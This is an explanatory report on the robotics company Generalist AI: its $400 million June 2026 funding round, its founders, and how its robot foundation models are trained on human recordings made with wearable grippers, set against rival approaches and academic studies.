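# Generalist AI's $400 Million Funding Round and the Robot Models It Pays For

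## The June 2026 round and the company that raised it

Generalist AI is a company in San Mateo, California, that trains AI models to control robots. It buys its robot arms from other manufacturers and makes the grippers itself, but most of its work goes into the software that controls how the arms move. That software is a robot foundation model (the company prefers "embodied foundation model"), which is one large neural network, trained on many kinds of physical activity, that engineers can adapt to many robots and tasks. Generalist released GEN-0 in November 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August 2026.

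On 4 June 2026 Generalist AI announced $400 million of new funding. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) put the valuation at $2 billion "including the money raised". This is a post-money valuation, meaning that investors priced the company at $1.6 billion before their cash went in. The company's announcement, *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, put its total funding at more than half a billion dollars, so most of that total came from this round. The company raised about $198 million more in August, according to 凤凰网's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites a US securities filing.

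The venture capital firm Radical Ventures led the June round. Rob Toews, a partner at Radical, described it as a Series B in *Building the Intelligence Layer for the Physical World*. The other new investors were 8VC, Union Square Ventures, Hanabi Capital and Norwest. Several earlier backers invested again: NVentures, the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia; Bezos Expeditions, which invests for Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos; and the venture firms Boldstart Ventures, Spark Capital and NFDG.

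Four individuals joined them: Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who runs the start-up World Labs; Bin Lin, co-founder of the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi; Eric Yuan, chief executive of Zoom; and Naval Ravikant, a technology investor. The company's announcement omits Yuan, but Bloomberg and The Robot Report's *Generalist raises $400M to scale its general-purpose AI models* (2026) include him. Li's presence is a weaker outside endorsement than it looks, because she is also Radical's Scientific Partner and World Labs is in Radical's portfolio.

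Generalist AI said it would spend the money on its next generation of models, a larger "physical data engine" (its operation for recording people's manual work), more computing and training infrastructure, and work with the industries that would use the robots. It gave no amounts or dates for any of these. The company's stated goal is "physical AGI", roughly a machine with general competence at physical work, but the announcement includes no test for when the company would have reached it. Generalist also declined to commit to "any single method or label", which leaves it free to change its technical approach.

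### The founders

Chief executive Pete Florence and chief technology officer Andrew Barry have known each other since they were doctoral students at MIT. Before they built robots together, they ran a children's education venture. More than 10,000 students had taken its hands-on engineering workshops, according to Florence's old homepage, *Pete Florence*.

Florence did his doctorate with the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, working first on quadcopters and then on computer vision for robot arms. His Dense Object Nets, a method for matching the same point on an object across different views, won a best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Robot Learning, according to The Gradient, an AI podcast that interviewed him. He then joined Google, where he worked on two influential models, PaLM-E and RT-2. PaLM-E was a language model that also took in images and robot sensor readings. RT-2 was an early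 vision-language-action model, meaning a network already trained on images and text that researchers then taught to output movements.

Andy Zeng, the chief scientist, worked alongside him at Google DeepMind. Zeng's homepage lists a Princeton doctorate and first place in one task of the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, where he led the machine learning for a joint MIT and Princeton team. It also lists TossingBot, a robot that learned to throw objects, and Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes the robot's control program. Of the work listed there, a less famous 2020 paper on learning to grasp from cheap demonstrations matters most for the company he later helped found. The paper was part of his early work on collecting robot data with handheld tools.

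Toews credits Florence and Zeng with co-inventing vision-language-action models. This praise from an investor needs some discounting, since large teams did the work. The PaLM-E paper has 22 authors, including Zeng, and lists Florence last, the position usually given to the senior researcher.

Barry came from the hardware side. His MIT doctorate was about keeping small fixed-wing drones from hitting trees, according to Olin College's *From the Robotics Lab to the Wet Lab*. He then spent five years at Boston Dynamics, mostly working on the arm of its four-legged robot Spot, before leaving robotics for the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, where he applied machine learning to gene therapy.

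Barry told the story of the founding in Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in April. The central idea was to have people record manual work with a handheld device, and it dates from about 2018, when Florence made a video of it in Tedrake's lab. None of them knew then what to do with a large amount of such data. They later learned from language models that they could train one very large network on all of it. Florence and Zeng were already applying language-model techniques to robots at DeepMind, but by Barry's account they could not collect as much data there as they wanted. Florence phoned him and said "We've got to scale this thing." Both men had newborn children, and Barry expected to spend six months on parental leave while they raised money. The money came much faster, and he had to quit his job.

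That was in 2024. Nvidia and Boldstart co-led the first round, according to Boldstart's *GeneralistAI*. The company stayed out of public view until March 2025, when Florence appeared on a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference and TechCrunch's *A key DeepMind robotics researcher left Google* reported its existence. In June 2026 Toews put the staff at roughly 40, which works out to about $10 million of new money per employee. Barry said half of them work in San Mateo and half in Somerville, near Boston.

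### Programmed robots and learned ones

An engineer programs a conventional factory arm with a series of positions, and the arm moves through them with great precision. The production line delivers every part to the same spot in the same orientation. If a box arrives a few centimetres to the left, the arm misses it. In its April 2026 post on GEN-1, Generalist AI traces this approach to the early 1960s and describes it as "precision and tightly controlling the robot's environment". It works extremely well in factories that can maintain that control, such as car plants, which use many of these arms.

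Engineers can loosen the restriction up to a point by adding sensors and more code. Barry gives the example of the door-opening behaviour that he and colleagues wrote for Spot. They divided the job into stages and wrote a separate controller, a piece of control code, for each. He described the result to Automated as a series of funnels, an image he associates with Tedrake. Each controller works from a range of starting situations, the mouth of the funnel, and brings the robot to a narrower range of end situations, the spout. The engineer arranges the funnels so that each spout empties into the next mouth. One controller might reach the handle, the next turn it, and the next push the door. If the robot ends up in a situation that none of the controllers covers, somebody has to notice the gap and write another one.

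Soft objects are even harder. To write code for threading a cable, a programmer needs a usable description of how the cable will bend when the gripper pulls it, and cables bend in too many ways. Barry said his team at Boston Dynamics never tried this on Spot because they did not know how.

A robot that runs on a learned model uses a neural network in place of a list of positions and separate controllers. Many times a second, the network takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs the next small movement. What the robot does in a given situation depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, which training sets from recorded examples. Engineers therefore change the robot's behaviour by changing the examples, which Barry calls "programming via data collection". In one case, the robot kept failing to push a hose into a foam pad because the recordings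 lacked one extra movement it needed. Barry spent about two hours repeating that movement and trained the model overnight, and the next day the robot did it.

Robots can learn mistakes the same way. If the people making the recordings often miss an object and then grasp it on the second try, the robot may learn to miss first. Barry says this has happened. The engineers can't fix the fault by deleting a line of code, so they have to find out which examples caused it or outweigh them with better ones.

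He is selling robots that run on learned models, although he also built a good programmed robot and is still proud of it. He mainly argues that a model trained on enough varied activity can handle a far wider range of conditions, so it often does something sensible in a situation that nobody foresaw. But its behaviour is harder to predict. An engineer can read a program and say what the arm will do, whereas a learned model has to be tested, and Generalist AI concedes that improvised behaviour is "at times a liability". Manufacturers have little reason to accept that unpredictability on a line where every part already arrives in the same place. Learned models have a better opportunity in work that programmed arms never took over, such as handling cloth, cables, bags and loosely packed parts.

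### How a robot model learns

The network trains on trajectories. A trajectory is a recording of one stretch of physical activity, with moment-by-moment sensor data and the movements of the hand or gripper. During training, the network receives the sensor data up to some moment and predicts the next movement. A computer can score the prediction automatically by comparing it with the actual next movement in the recording.

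The score is the next-action prediction error. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* it is the squared distance between two actions:

error = ‖a − â‖²

Here a is the recorded action and â the predicted one. Each is a list of numbers, which might describe the gripper's position, its angle and how far it is open. The formula subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. Suppose a person moved the gripper 10 millimetres right and 0 up, and the model predicted 8 millimetres right and 1 up. The differences are 2 and 1, so the error is 4 + 1 = 5. A lower error is better, and researchers measure it on recordings they kept out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

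This number is easy to compute because it takes no robot, and it appears throughout the company's evidence, but it doesn't measure how often a robot succeeds. A robot acts on its own predictions, so a small error puts it in a slightly different place for the next one, and these deviations can add up until it drops the object. Squared error can also mislead when there are two good ways to do something. If half the people in the recordings reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the lowest average error goes down the middle and hits the bottle. A falling error is a good sign, but only trials on a physical robot show whether the robot finishes the job.

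To reduce the error, a training program adjusts the weights in gradient steps. It takes a batch of examples, computes the average error, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. These slopes together form the gradient. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

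Each such update is one gradient step. The number of steps matters commercially because it roughly measures how much training a new task requires. Adapting earlier robot models to one new task typically took tens of thousands of steps, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

Most of the steps happen in pretraining, the first stage, which uses broad data not chosen for any particular task. Post-training then adapts the model to one task or one robot with a much smaller set of examples, usually by fine-tuning, which means taking further gradient steps on those examples. The hope is that pretraining teaches the model what most manual tasks have in common, such as how objects slide, tip and deform, so that post-training only has to add the details of the task or robot. Generalist's rival Physical Intelligence made the same case for its first model,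 π0, comparing it to a person who learns a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience.

The post-trained model controls an end effector, the tool at the end of a robot arm. The tool may be a two-fingered gripper, a suction pad or a five-fingered hand, and a model trained with one does not automatically work with another.

The usual way to collect such examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the sensor data and the movements. Teleoperation also gave the founders a reason to leave arm-building to others. If a person can do a delicate job through a robot arm, the arm is mechanically good enough and the missing part is the control, so the company should take its risks on control, as Barry told Automated. He finds teleoperation much less attractive as a source of training data. Every hour of recording requires a working robot,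 power and an operator, and the work has to be brought to the robot. Generalist AI also notes that operators work more slowly and less fluidly than they would by hand, because they see the scene poorly, have to cope with a delay and cannot feel the forces on the gripper.

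## How the training data are collected

Language models train on text that people wrote for other reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text existed. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites both figures and points out that robotics has no comparable stock of existing data.

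A trajectory records movements as numbers, which the internet's many videos of hands at work don't provide. A video of someone opening a jar, for example, contains no measurements of the wrist's path or the grip. Software can estimate these from the picture, with errors. Hongyi Chen, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, leads a project that attempts this with ordinary video. In CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*, he calls gathering examples of manipulation "much more difficult than gathering text or images from the internet".

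Teleoperation produces recordings that fit the robot exactly because they come from the robot itself. Some companies devote whole buildings to having people steer robots through chores. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the resulting recordings are useful.

Teleoperation would limit the variety of the recordings more than their volume. In November 2025 Generalist AI was adding over 10,000 hours of recordings a week, and 250 people recording for 40 hours each would produce 10,000. Teleoperation would also require at least 250 robots, which a company with $400 million could buy. Moving those robots through thousands of homes, bakeries and warehouses would be much harder, so most of the recordings would show the same few rooms.

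### From a person's hands to a trajectory

Generalist's solution was to record people instead of robots. They wear what the company calls "data hands", which Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images during manual work. The devices strap to the wrists and turn each hand into something like a robot's gripper, according to a Forbes description that the newsletter FutureParty quotes.

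The company has published little about the design, but Barry told Automated that it produces "UMI-style data", named after the Universal Manipulation Interface, a 2024 academic device whose plans are public. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu et al., 2024) describes every step in turning such a recording into training data, so it is the best guide to the process.

The UMI gripper is a 3D-printed pincer with soft fingers, which a person holds and closes with a trigger. Its only sensor is a GoPro camera. The printed gripper costs $73 in parts, the camera and accessories add $298, and together they weigh 780 grams. In a new place, the person first moves the gripper slowly around the scene for about a minute so that software can build a map. Then the person does a task repeatedly, such as putting an espresso cup on its saucer with the handle facing left.

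Afterwards, software compares each video frame with the map to work out where the gripper was and how it was tilted. Motion sensors inside the camera help when a fast movement blurs the picture. Printed markers on the fingers show how far open they were. When Chi and colleagues checked this tracking against a laboratory motion-capture system, the average position error was 6.1 millimetres. The resulting trajectory has an image, a gripper position and an opening width for every moment.

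The same fingers and camera then go on the end of a robot arm, so the robot sees almost exactly what the camera saw during the recording. Barry says this is why Generalist makes both the wearable device and the robot's gripper.

Even when the hardware matches, the software needs to correct for delays. Images and movements line up in time in the recordings, but a real robot's camera and motors lag by different amounts. When Chi and colleagues had a robot toss objects into bins, it succeeded 87.5% of the time with software that compensated for the lags, and 57.5% of the time with the same model but no compensation.

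The researchers also compared recording speeds. Over 15 minutes, one person collected cup demonstrations more than three times as fast with the gripper as by steering a robot with a 3D mouse. On the tossing task, the 3D mouse produced no successful demonstrations. But a 3D mouse is awkward to use, and the paper mentions easier controllers, so the gripper's speed advantage over good teleoperation equipment is probably smaller.

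The portable gripper's larger benefit was more varied training data. Three people used it to record 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 places in a total of 12 person-hours. A model trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 43 of 60 trials (71.7%) at a café table and a water fountain that were not in its training data. A model trained only on 305 laboratory demonstrations failed all 20 of its trials there, though its smaller training set may explain some of the difference.

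Mitchell (2026), in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*, writes that UMI "quickly became the foundation" for Generalist. Mitchell is a venture investor, and this account oversimplifies the history. Generalist's founders had the idea years before UMI, and the influence probably ran both ways. In the UMI paper, Chi and colleagues cite Zeng's 2020 grasping paper and thank Zeng and Florence for discussions. Tedrake, Florence's old supervisor, is a co-author. UMI did show publicly that recordings made without a robot could teach a robot to do fast, two-handed work.

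### Half a million hours

Generalist spent most of its first year learning how to collect data at scale. Barry told Automated that the company tried mailing the devices to people with instructions such as "Do your laundry", but many recipients were too confused to take part. The company also tried bringing people into its offices. Working with partner companies that have large workforces helped most. Generalist trains these partners, which then train their own staff. The company built robots that year mainly to check that the recordings worked on them, because half a million hours of useless data "would be a disaster".

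The recordings amount to petabytes of data, too much to upload over a home internet connection, so Generalist AI built its own upload machines and had dedicated internet lines laid to some sites. Its partners' recordings range from set tasks to "do-anything" sessions, and the company compares how much each kind improves a model.

Generalist had 270,000 hours of data by November 2025. In April 2026 it put the total at over half a million, which implies at least 10,500 hours a week since November and is consistent with the earlier rate. In July, Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* again gave "more than half a million hours", although at 10,000 hours a week the total would have been around 650,000 by then. The GEN-1.5 announcement in August mentions a search over 1,891,392 scenes but gives no hours. Collection may well have continued at the same rate, but the company has published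 no total that would confirm it.

Generalist AI also reported that its training system could absorb 6.85 years of recorded experience per day. In hours, that is:

6.85 years × 365 days × 24 hours ≈ 60,000 hours per day of training

270,000 hours ÷ 60,000 hours per day = 4.5 days

One pass over the November 2025 dataset would therefore take about four and a half days. The 10,000 hours of new recordings made each week would take four hours. The computers can process recordings far faster than people can make them.

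In the GEN-1 post, Generalist AI wrote that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 trained "without any robot data". This applies only to pretraining. Post-training does use robots, and each of the main GEN-1 results took about one hour of robot recordings. The GEN-0 post seems to conflict with this, because it credited the company's data operation to thousands of "data collection devices and robots". Those robots most likely supplied post-training data, although the company has not said so. The company also uses the phrase "robot data operations" for work that is mostly people wearing grippers, which adds to the confusion. For GEN-1.5, the company says that pretraining used no simulated data but makes no equivalent statement about robot data.

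### What other companies use

Physical Intelligence trains its models largely on data from teleoperated robots. The Toyota Research Institute has combined the two methods, training one of its models on 468 hours of in-house robot data and 32 hours of UMI recordings, according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, an article on robot training data.

Other companies leave people's hands free and record them with a head-mounted camera, then use software to estimate the hand movements from the video. This is cheaper and less intrusive than using a gripper, but the estimates are noisier than direct measurements. The same article describes a deal that gives Figure, a humanoid robot maker, access to more than 100,000 homes owned by the property company Brookfield for this kind of recording. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former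 Meta researchers, pays gig workers to film themselves and says it has three leading AI laboratories as customers.

Genesis AI adds gloves with sensors that measure the fingers directly. More than 100 workers wear the gloves along with headset cameras, according to Dina (2026) in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*.

Simulation needs no people or physical robots. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once in a program that imitates physics, and the data cost almost nothing once the program exists. But simulators do not always capture flexible objects or rapidly changing contacts, as RAI Institute's *Handheld Robotic Data Collection* explains, and Generalist wants to sell robots for work that involves them. GEN-1.5's pretraining contains no simulated data, although Generalist AI has prompted the finished model with a simulated example. Genesis built its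 own simulator, which Dina describes as a place to test its model across millions of scenarios.

### How well human recordings transfer

Several outside groups have tested whether robots can learn from recordings of people. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *EgoScale*, at Nvidia, whose venture arm has invested in Generalist. They pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video of bare hands. They tested it on a robot with five-fingered hands, using five fiddly tasks such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. For most tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on 100 teleoperated demonstrations.

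The researchers repeated the pretraining with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video to see whether the amount mattered. The average score rose at every step, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives credit for partial progress (picking up a single card earns 0.5 even if the robot never places it), so 0.71 does not mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. The steady rise is still good evidence for Generalist's general bet that more data produces better robot models, and it comes from a dataset about one twenty-fourth the size of Generalist's.

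Robot data remained important. Zheng and colleagues added an intermediate training stage with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, all made with the same camera setup. After this stage, the robot learned to fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models that skipped either the large human dataset or the intermediate stage failed.

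A less encouraging result comes from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, took an existing robot model and fine-tuned it on a half-and-half mix of robot data and human video. They recorded 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of the main tasks, and tested the robot on situations that appeared only in that video:

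| Test | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

But the human video helped only when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. If that were true of all human data, Generalist's pretraining, which uses no robot data, should not work.

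The type of recording may explain the difference. Kareer and colleagues could not reliably tell from video how far a hand was open, so they left that out, and their model learned from robot data alone when to open and close the gripper. A wearable gripper measures the opening directly, and its camera records the same view the robot's camera will have. The hardware therefore supplies most of the correspondence between a human hand and a gripper, which a model would have to learn from bare-hand video. Nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of data at Generalist's scale, so this explanation is still a guess.

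A smaller experiment compared human video directly with teleoperation. HumanEgo, a University of Maryland system, averaged 92.5% success on four tasks with 30 minutes of human video per task and 75% with 15 minutes, according to the university's computing institute, UMIACS. It outperformed teleoperation by 41% when both kinds of data took equally long to collect. Four tasks are too few to settle which method is better, but equal recording time is the right comparison for a company deciding how its collectors should use their time.

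By Generalist's own account, its robots do much better with the pretraining than without it. For instance, the company reports that GEN-0 succeeded at servicing robot vacuum cleaners 50% of the time, compared with 2% for a version with no pretraining.

The company's figure of one hour of robot data per task excludes recordings of people doing that task. Samantha Castellanos, the company's founding mechanical engineer, told Mitchell that to teach GEN-1 to use new tools, such as a screwdriver and a tape dispenser, the team first recorded people using each tool for between 2 and 80 hours. They then ran the model trained on those recordings on a robot and recorded between 4 and 80 minutes of its work for further training.

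### What a pincer leaves out

A human hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend or rotate (Ngowi, 2026, *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures into robot training data*). Generalist's standard gripper has one, because it only opens and closes. People wearing the device can't do anything that requires moving their fingers separately, such as rolling a screw between thumb and forefinger.

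Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of such a loss by removing the finger movements from their training data and keeping only the wrist movements. The robot then did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. However, their robot had five-fingered hands, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper has far less to learn about finger movement.

Castellanos defended the simple gripper to Mitchell, saying that simple hardware breaks less and that a factory loses only the two minutes of production it takes to swap a finger. By July 2026 Generalist had also recorded data with about 9,000 variations of end effector, including tongs, whisks and five-fingered hands. It argued that restricting robots to human-like hands would be "a failure of imagination". That may be right for factories, which can fit a special tool for each job, but it is less convincing for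 a household robot that has to handle both buttons and saucepans.

Cameras also don't record what a person feels through a handheld gripper. UMI captures some of this indirectly, because its soft fingers bend more when the grip tightens. Researchers have since been adding dedicated sensors. The bibliography of *RUMI* (2026), a paper on a gripper with haptic feedback, includes 2025 and 2026 designs that measure force or touch at the fingertips, and others that record individual fingers. Generalist has not published a list of the sensors in its own device.

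People also reach into places that a robot arm cannot. When Chi and colleagues moved their cup model to a second make of arm, the model failed in 2 of 20 trials, both times because a joint reached its limit. They can filter out recordings that a robot could not follow, but only once they know which robot will be used and where it will stand.

The device also slows the wearer down. In the cup task, people using a UMI gripper worked at 48% of their bare-handed speed. Kareer and colleagues prefer cameras because, they argue, people find it hard to work naturally with such devices. They work for a competitor, but the UMI measurements support their argument.

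### The people who wear them

Generalist has sent thousands of its grippers to people around the world, who wear them for ordinary tasks such as fastening zip ties and opening bags of chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*. Even with only 2,000 devices, 10,000 hours of data a week would average just five hours per device.

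Barry described two pay arrangements to Automated. Some people wear the device during a job they already have and receive money on top of their wages. Others get paid to wear it while they do whatever they like, often at home. He gave no amounts, and the company's posts about its models contain none.

Some of these workers are helping to train machines that could later do their jobs. Barry says the company is "very, very upfront" about this, and that it caused less trouble than he had expected. He says some people were enthusiastic, especially those who disliked the job, while others were less so. This is an employer's account, with none from the collectors themselves, and it doesn't establish how easily workers can refuse when the request comes through the company that pays their wages.

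Generalist AI's privacy practices are even less clear. The recordings come from thousands of homes and workplaces, and a wrist camera films whatever surrounds the task. UMI's lens, for comparison, covers 155 degrees. Generalist AI has shown an internal search tool that plays dataset clips matching a typed description. In its posts, the company does not explain how long it keeps the videos, whether it blurs faces, or what it does about family members and co-workers who are filmed without having agreed to take part.

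## What the model takes in, what it puts out and how it fits different robots

Once trained, the network controls a robot in a loop. The robot's cameras and other sensors capture the scene, the network outputs the next movements, the arms carry them out, and the sensors capture the result. In Generalist's *Research Preview*, an early set of video demonstrations, one neural network turned camera pixels into movements, without the separate hand-written stages that Barry's team built for Spot's door-opening.

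### The loop and its timing

GEN-1.5 takes in video, other sensor readings, language and proprioception (the robot's reading of its own joint positions). Generalist AI does not say what the other sensors are. Force sensors are natural candidates, since a camera can't directly show how hard a gripper is squeezing, but robots manage more without them than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer recalls visiting Physical Intelligence and learning that its robots had no force sensing, which he had assumed they would need to insert a key or spread peanut butter.

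The model takes in the last 30 seconds of video. A robot needs some memory because a single image often doesn't show what has already happened. A jar looks much the same before and after one twist of the lid, so a robot that saw only the current image could lose track of which step it was on.

The output is a stream of movements at 100 per second, or one every 10 milliseconds. A large network may need longer than that to compute anything. Suppose it takes 200 milliseconds to turn its inputs into an output (an assumption, since Generalist AI has published no figure). If each output contained one movement, the arm would move for 10 milliseconds and then wait for 190. To keep the arm moving, each output has to cover the whole time until the next one arrives:

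200 milliseconds ÷ 10 milliseconds per movement = 20 movements

Planning ahead keeps the arm moving but slows its reactions. The network takes 200 milliseconds to turn a camera picture into 20 movements. The arm carries them out over the next 200 milliseconds while the network processes a second picture. If a cup slips just after the first picture, the slip first appears in the second, so the arm can't react until about 400 milliseconds after the slip. By then a falling cup has dropped almost 80 centimetres. A network that took 20 milliseconds would need to plan only two movements ahead and could respond within 40 milliseconds.

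Generalist AI reports that its robots sometimes reach for falling objects, so the real delay is probably shorter than 200 milliseconds. The company describes GEN-1.5's output as "100 Hz action trajectories", which suggests each output contains a sequence of movements, but it has not said how long each sequence is.

### Harmonic Reasoning

Larger networks lengthen the delay because each output takes more arithmetic, and Generalist AI had already built versions of GEN-0 with more than 10 billion weights. One way to avoid this is to have a large, slow model decide what to do and a smaller, faster one move the arm. Epoch AI gives two examples of language models used for the deciding. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and Elon Musk has described Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus robots.

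Generalist AI calls its approach "Harmonic Reasoning", which it defines only briefly in the GEN-0 post, as training models "to simultaneously think and act seamlessly". The newsletter Data Points adds that the models process "asynchronous streams of sensing and action tokens". Tokens are the small units of data that the network processes, and asynchronous streams each run at their own pace. Presumably, new images can enter the network while it is still putting out movements based on earlier ones, so the arm doesn't have to stop and wait.

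The arm in the timing example also kept moving while the network computed. Engineers can add this kind of overlap to a finished model, so the new part is probably that Generalist trains its models to work this way from the start. Generalist's July 2026 post lists harmonic reasoning as a separate part of the network, between sensor processing and actuation.

Generalist AI has not explained whether the "thinking" consists of words, predicted images or numbers that no person could read, how long it takes, or what computer it runs on. The company credits a newer version of Harmonic Reasoning with part of GEN-1's speed, but it also credits learning from experience and the fast human movements in its recordings. It has not published a test with the feature switched off, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributes.

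### What the network learns first

Robot companies disagree about what a network should learn before it learns to move. Google's work in 2023 set the pattern for several years. PaLM-E generated written instructions that separate controllers carried out. RT-2, which followed in July, generated the robot's actions directly. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that RT-2 was also far larger than earlier robot models.

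The argument for such vision-language-action models is that the internet's images and text include nearly every common object, so a robot whose network was trained on them may be able to pick out a stapler even if none of its trajectories contains one. Physical Intelligence built π0 this way, starting with vision-language training and then adding open robot datasets and its own recordings. The design is still widely used. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, lists Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 among current examples.

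The weakness is that recognising an object takes much less detail than handling it. A network can caption a photograph of a cable without retaining exactly where the cable bends, but a robot needs that information to grip it.

A world model takes in the current scene and a possible action and predicts the scene that would follow, so a robot can compare several actions before choosing one. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes a system of this general kind from Yilun Du's group at Harvard, which generates video of what might happen next before the robot moves. Such models can learn how things fall, fold and pour from ordinary footage without robots. The chief executive of Rhoda AI, a start-up that trains robots on video, told Brian Heater, the host of Automated, that for many tasks the company's models learned more efficiently from footage of other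 activities.

A newer design, the world-action model, starts from a network already trained on video and predicts both the coming scene and the robot's movements. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes these models as a small subfield in October 2025, with new papers appearing almost daily some months later. Generating video takes computing time, which slows the robot's reactions, and a convincing video can still show a fingertip several millimetres from where it would really land.

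Florence argues for a third approach in Generalist's *Beyond World Models* (2026). About 99% of GEN-1's weights had no earlier training on web text or images. Florence calls vision-language training a "crutch" that researchers needed while robot data were scarce, and he thinks video is another. He argues that Generalist can do without both because it has more than half a million hours of recordings, and that it can then control every part of the design.

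Barry told Automated that a network has limited capacity, which engineers can fill with Wikipedia or with knowledge of friction and contact. He said nobody becomes a good skier by reading Wikipedia. According to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, Generalist also thinks a borrowed network can bring wrong preconceptions that interfere with learning from good physical data.

This is a reasonable argument, but the company has published little evidence for it. Barry said that before Generalist had much data, its engineers tried removing the last 1% of borrowed weights, and performance got worse. They have not repeated the test, though he suspects the model could now do without borrowed weights. The company has not said what the 1% does.

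Generalist's charts also use "from scratch" in a second sense, which can mislead readers. The GEN-1 post compares the company's models with a "from-scratch" version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining of any kind and did badly. The comparison shows the value of pretraining, but not whether the company's recordings work better without vision-language training first. To test that, Generalist would have to train two networks of the same size on the same half a million hours of recordings, one starting from a vision-language model and the other with no prior training. It has published no such comparison.

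The three approaches also overlap. Florence writes that the company has spent over a year combining ideas from vision-language-action models and world models, and that GEN-1 is not "just a world model", so it may partly be one. GEN-1.5 also accepts language. The approaches differ mainly in the order and proportions in which they combine types of data. Barry regards language and web video as additions to a physical base, while Physical Intelligence began with language and images and added physical data later.

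### Fitting one model to many arms

GEN-1 is first trained on robot data in post-training, so it has to learn to control the robot and do the task at the same time. GEN-0 had already worked on arms with six and seven degrees of freedom and on semi-humanoid robots with 16 or more. An arm needs at least six to put its gripper at any position and angle. A seventh lets it reach the same gripper position and angle with its elbow in different places.

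Different arms can share a model because much of a task happens at the gripper. If a network outputs where the gripper should go next, standard software can calculate the joint angles for whichever arm is holding it (inverse kinematics). The academic UMI gripper relies on this method. Generalist has not said whether its models output gripper positions or joint angles.

The model seems to work in new rooms with little trouble. Barry told Automated that tasks transfer between the San Mateo and Somerville offices with no new data, and that a demonstration at Nvidia's GTC conference worked although nobody had recorded data there. He also said that when a visitor asked what would happen with the lights off, the team turned them off and saw no difference. He gave no success rates for these examples.

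A new tool changes more than a new room does, because it alters what happens at the point of contact. Tongs spring back when the robot squeezes them, and a spatula presses along a whole edge. To estimate how much a model has to learn for each tool, Generalist compared GEN-1's weights before and after fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_ft − W₀

Here W₀ is the list of weights after pretraining, W_ft is the list after fine-tuning on the tool, and ΔW is the difference between them. The company reports the size of this change relative to the size of the model's weights. If a model had only two weights, 3 and 4, their combined size would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. If fine-tuning moved them by 0.3 and 0.4, the change would have a size of 0.5, or 10% of 5.

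For GEN-1, the change ranged from 2.5% to 11.4% depending on the tool, with a power screwdriver requiring a larger change than tongs. Generalist also looked at which part of the network had changed and found that whisks altered the sensor-processing weights far more than peelers did, probably because thin wires are hard to see. The company concluded that it should record more thin tools.

The change in weights is only a rough measure of how hard a tool is to learn. Weights generally change more when training lasts longer or takes bigger steps, and the company does not say whether every tool had the same training. The post also gives no success rates, so a small change could mean that the model already had most of the skills it needed or that it never learned to use the tool well. When GEN-1.5 learned new tasks in ten gradient steps, its weights changed by less than 0.15%. That is at least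 16 times less than the smallest change for any tool, but GEN-1.5 is a different model and its training was probably much shorter.

In another test, engineers swapped the robot's end effector mid-task and let the same model continue. The model changed how it gripped and kept working towards the same goal. Generalist says training on many tools makes the model take account of whichever one its cameras show. In its post, Generalist doesn't say how many swaps the engineers tried or how many worked.

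Generalist argues from results like these that, given a model that understands physical interaction, "the shape of the hand becomes secondary to the intelligence that drives it". The evidence partly supports this for control software. One base model has run tongs, whisks, screwdrivers and five-fingered hands, whereas an engineer writing conventional code would have had to start again for most of them. But Castellanos's team still had to record people using each new tool before the robot practised with it.

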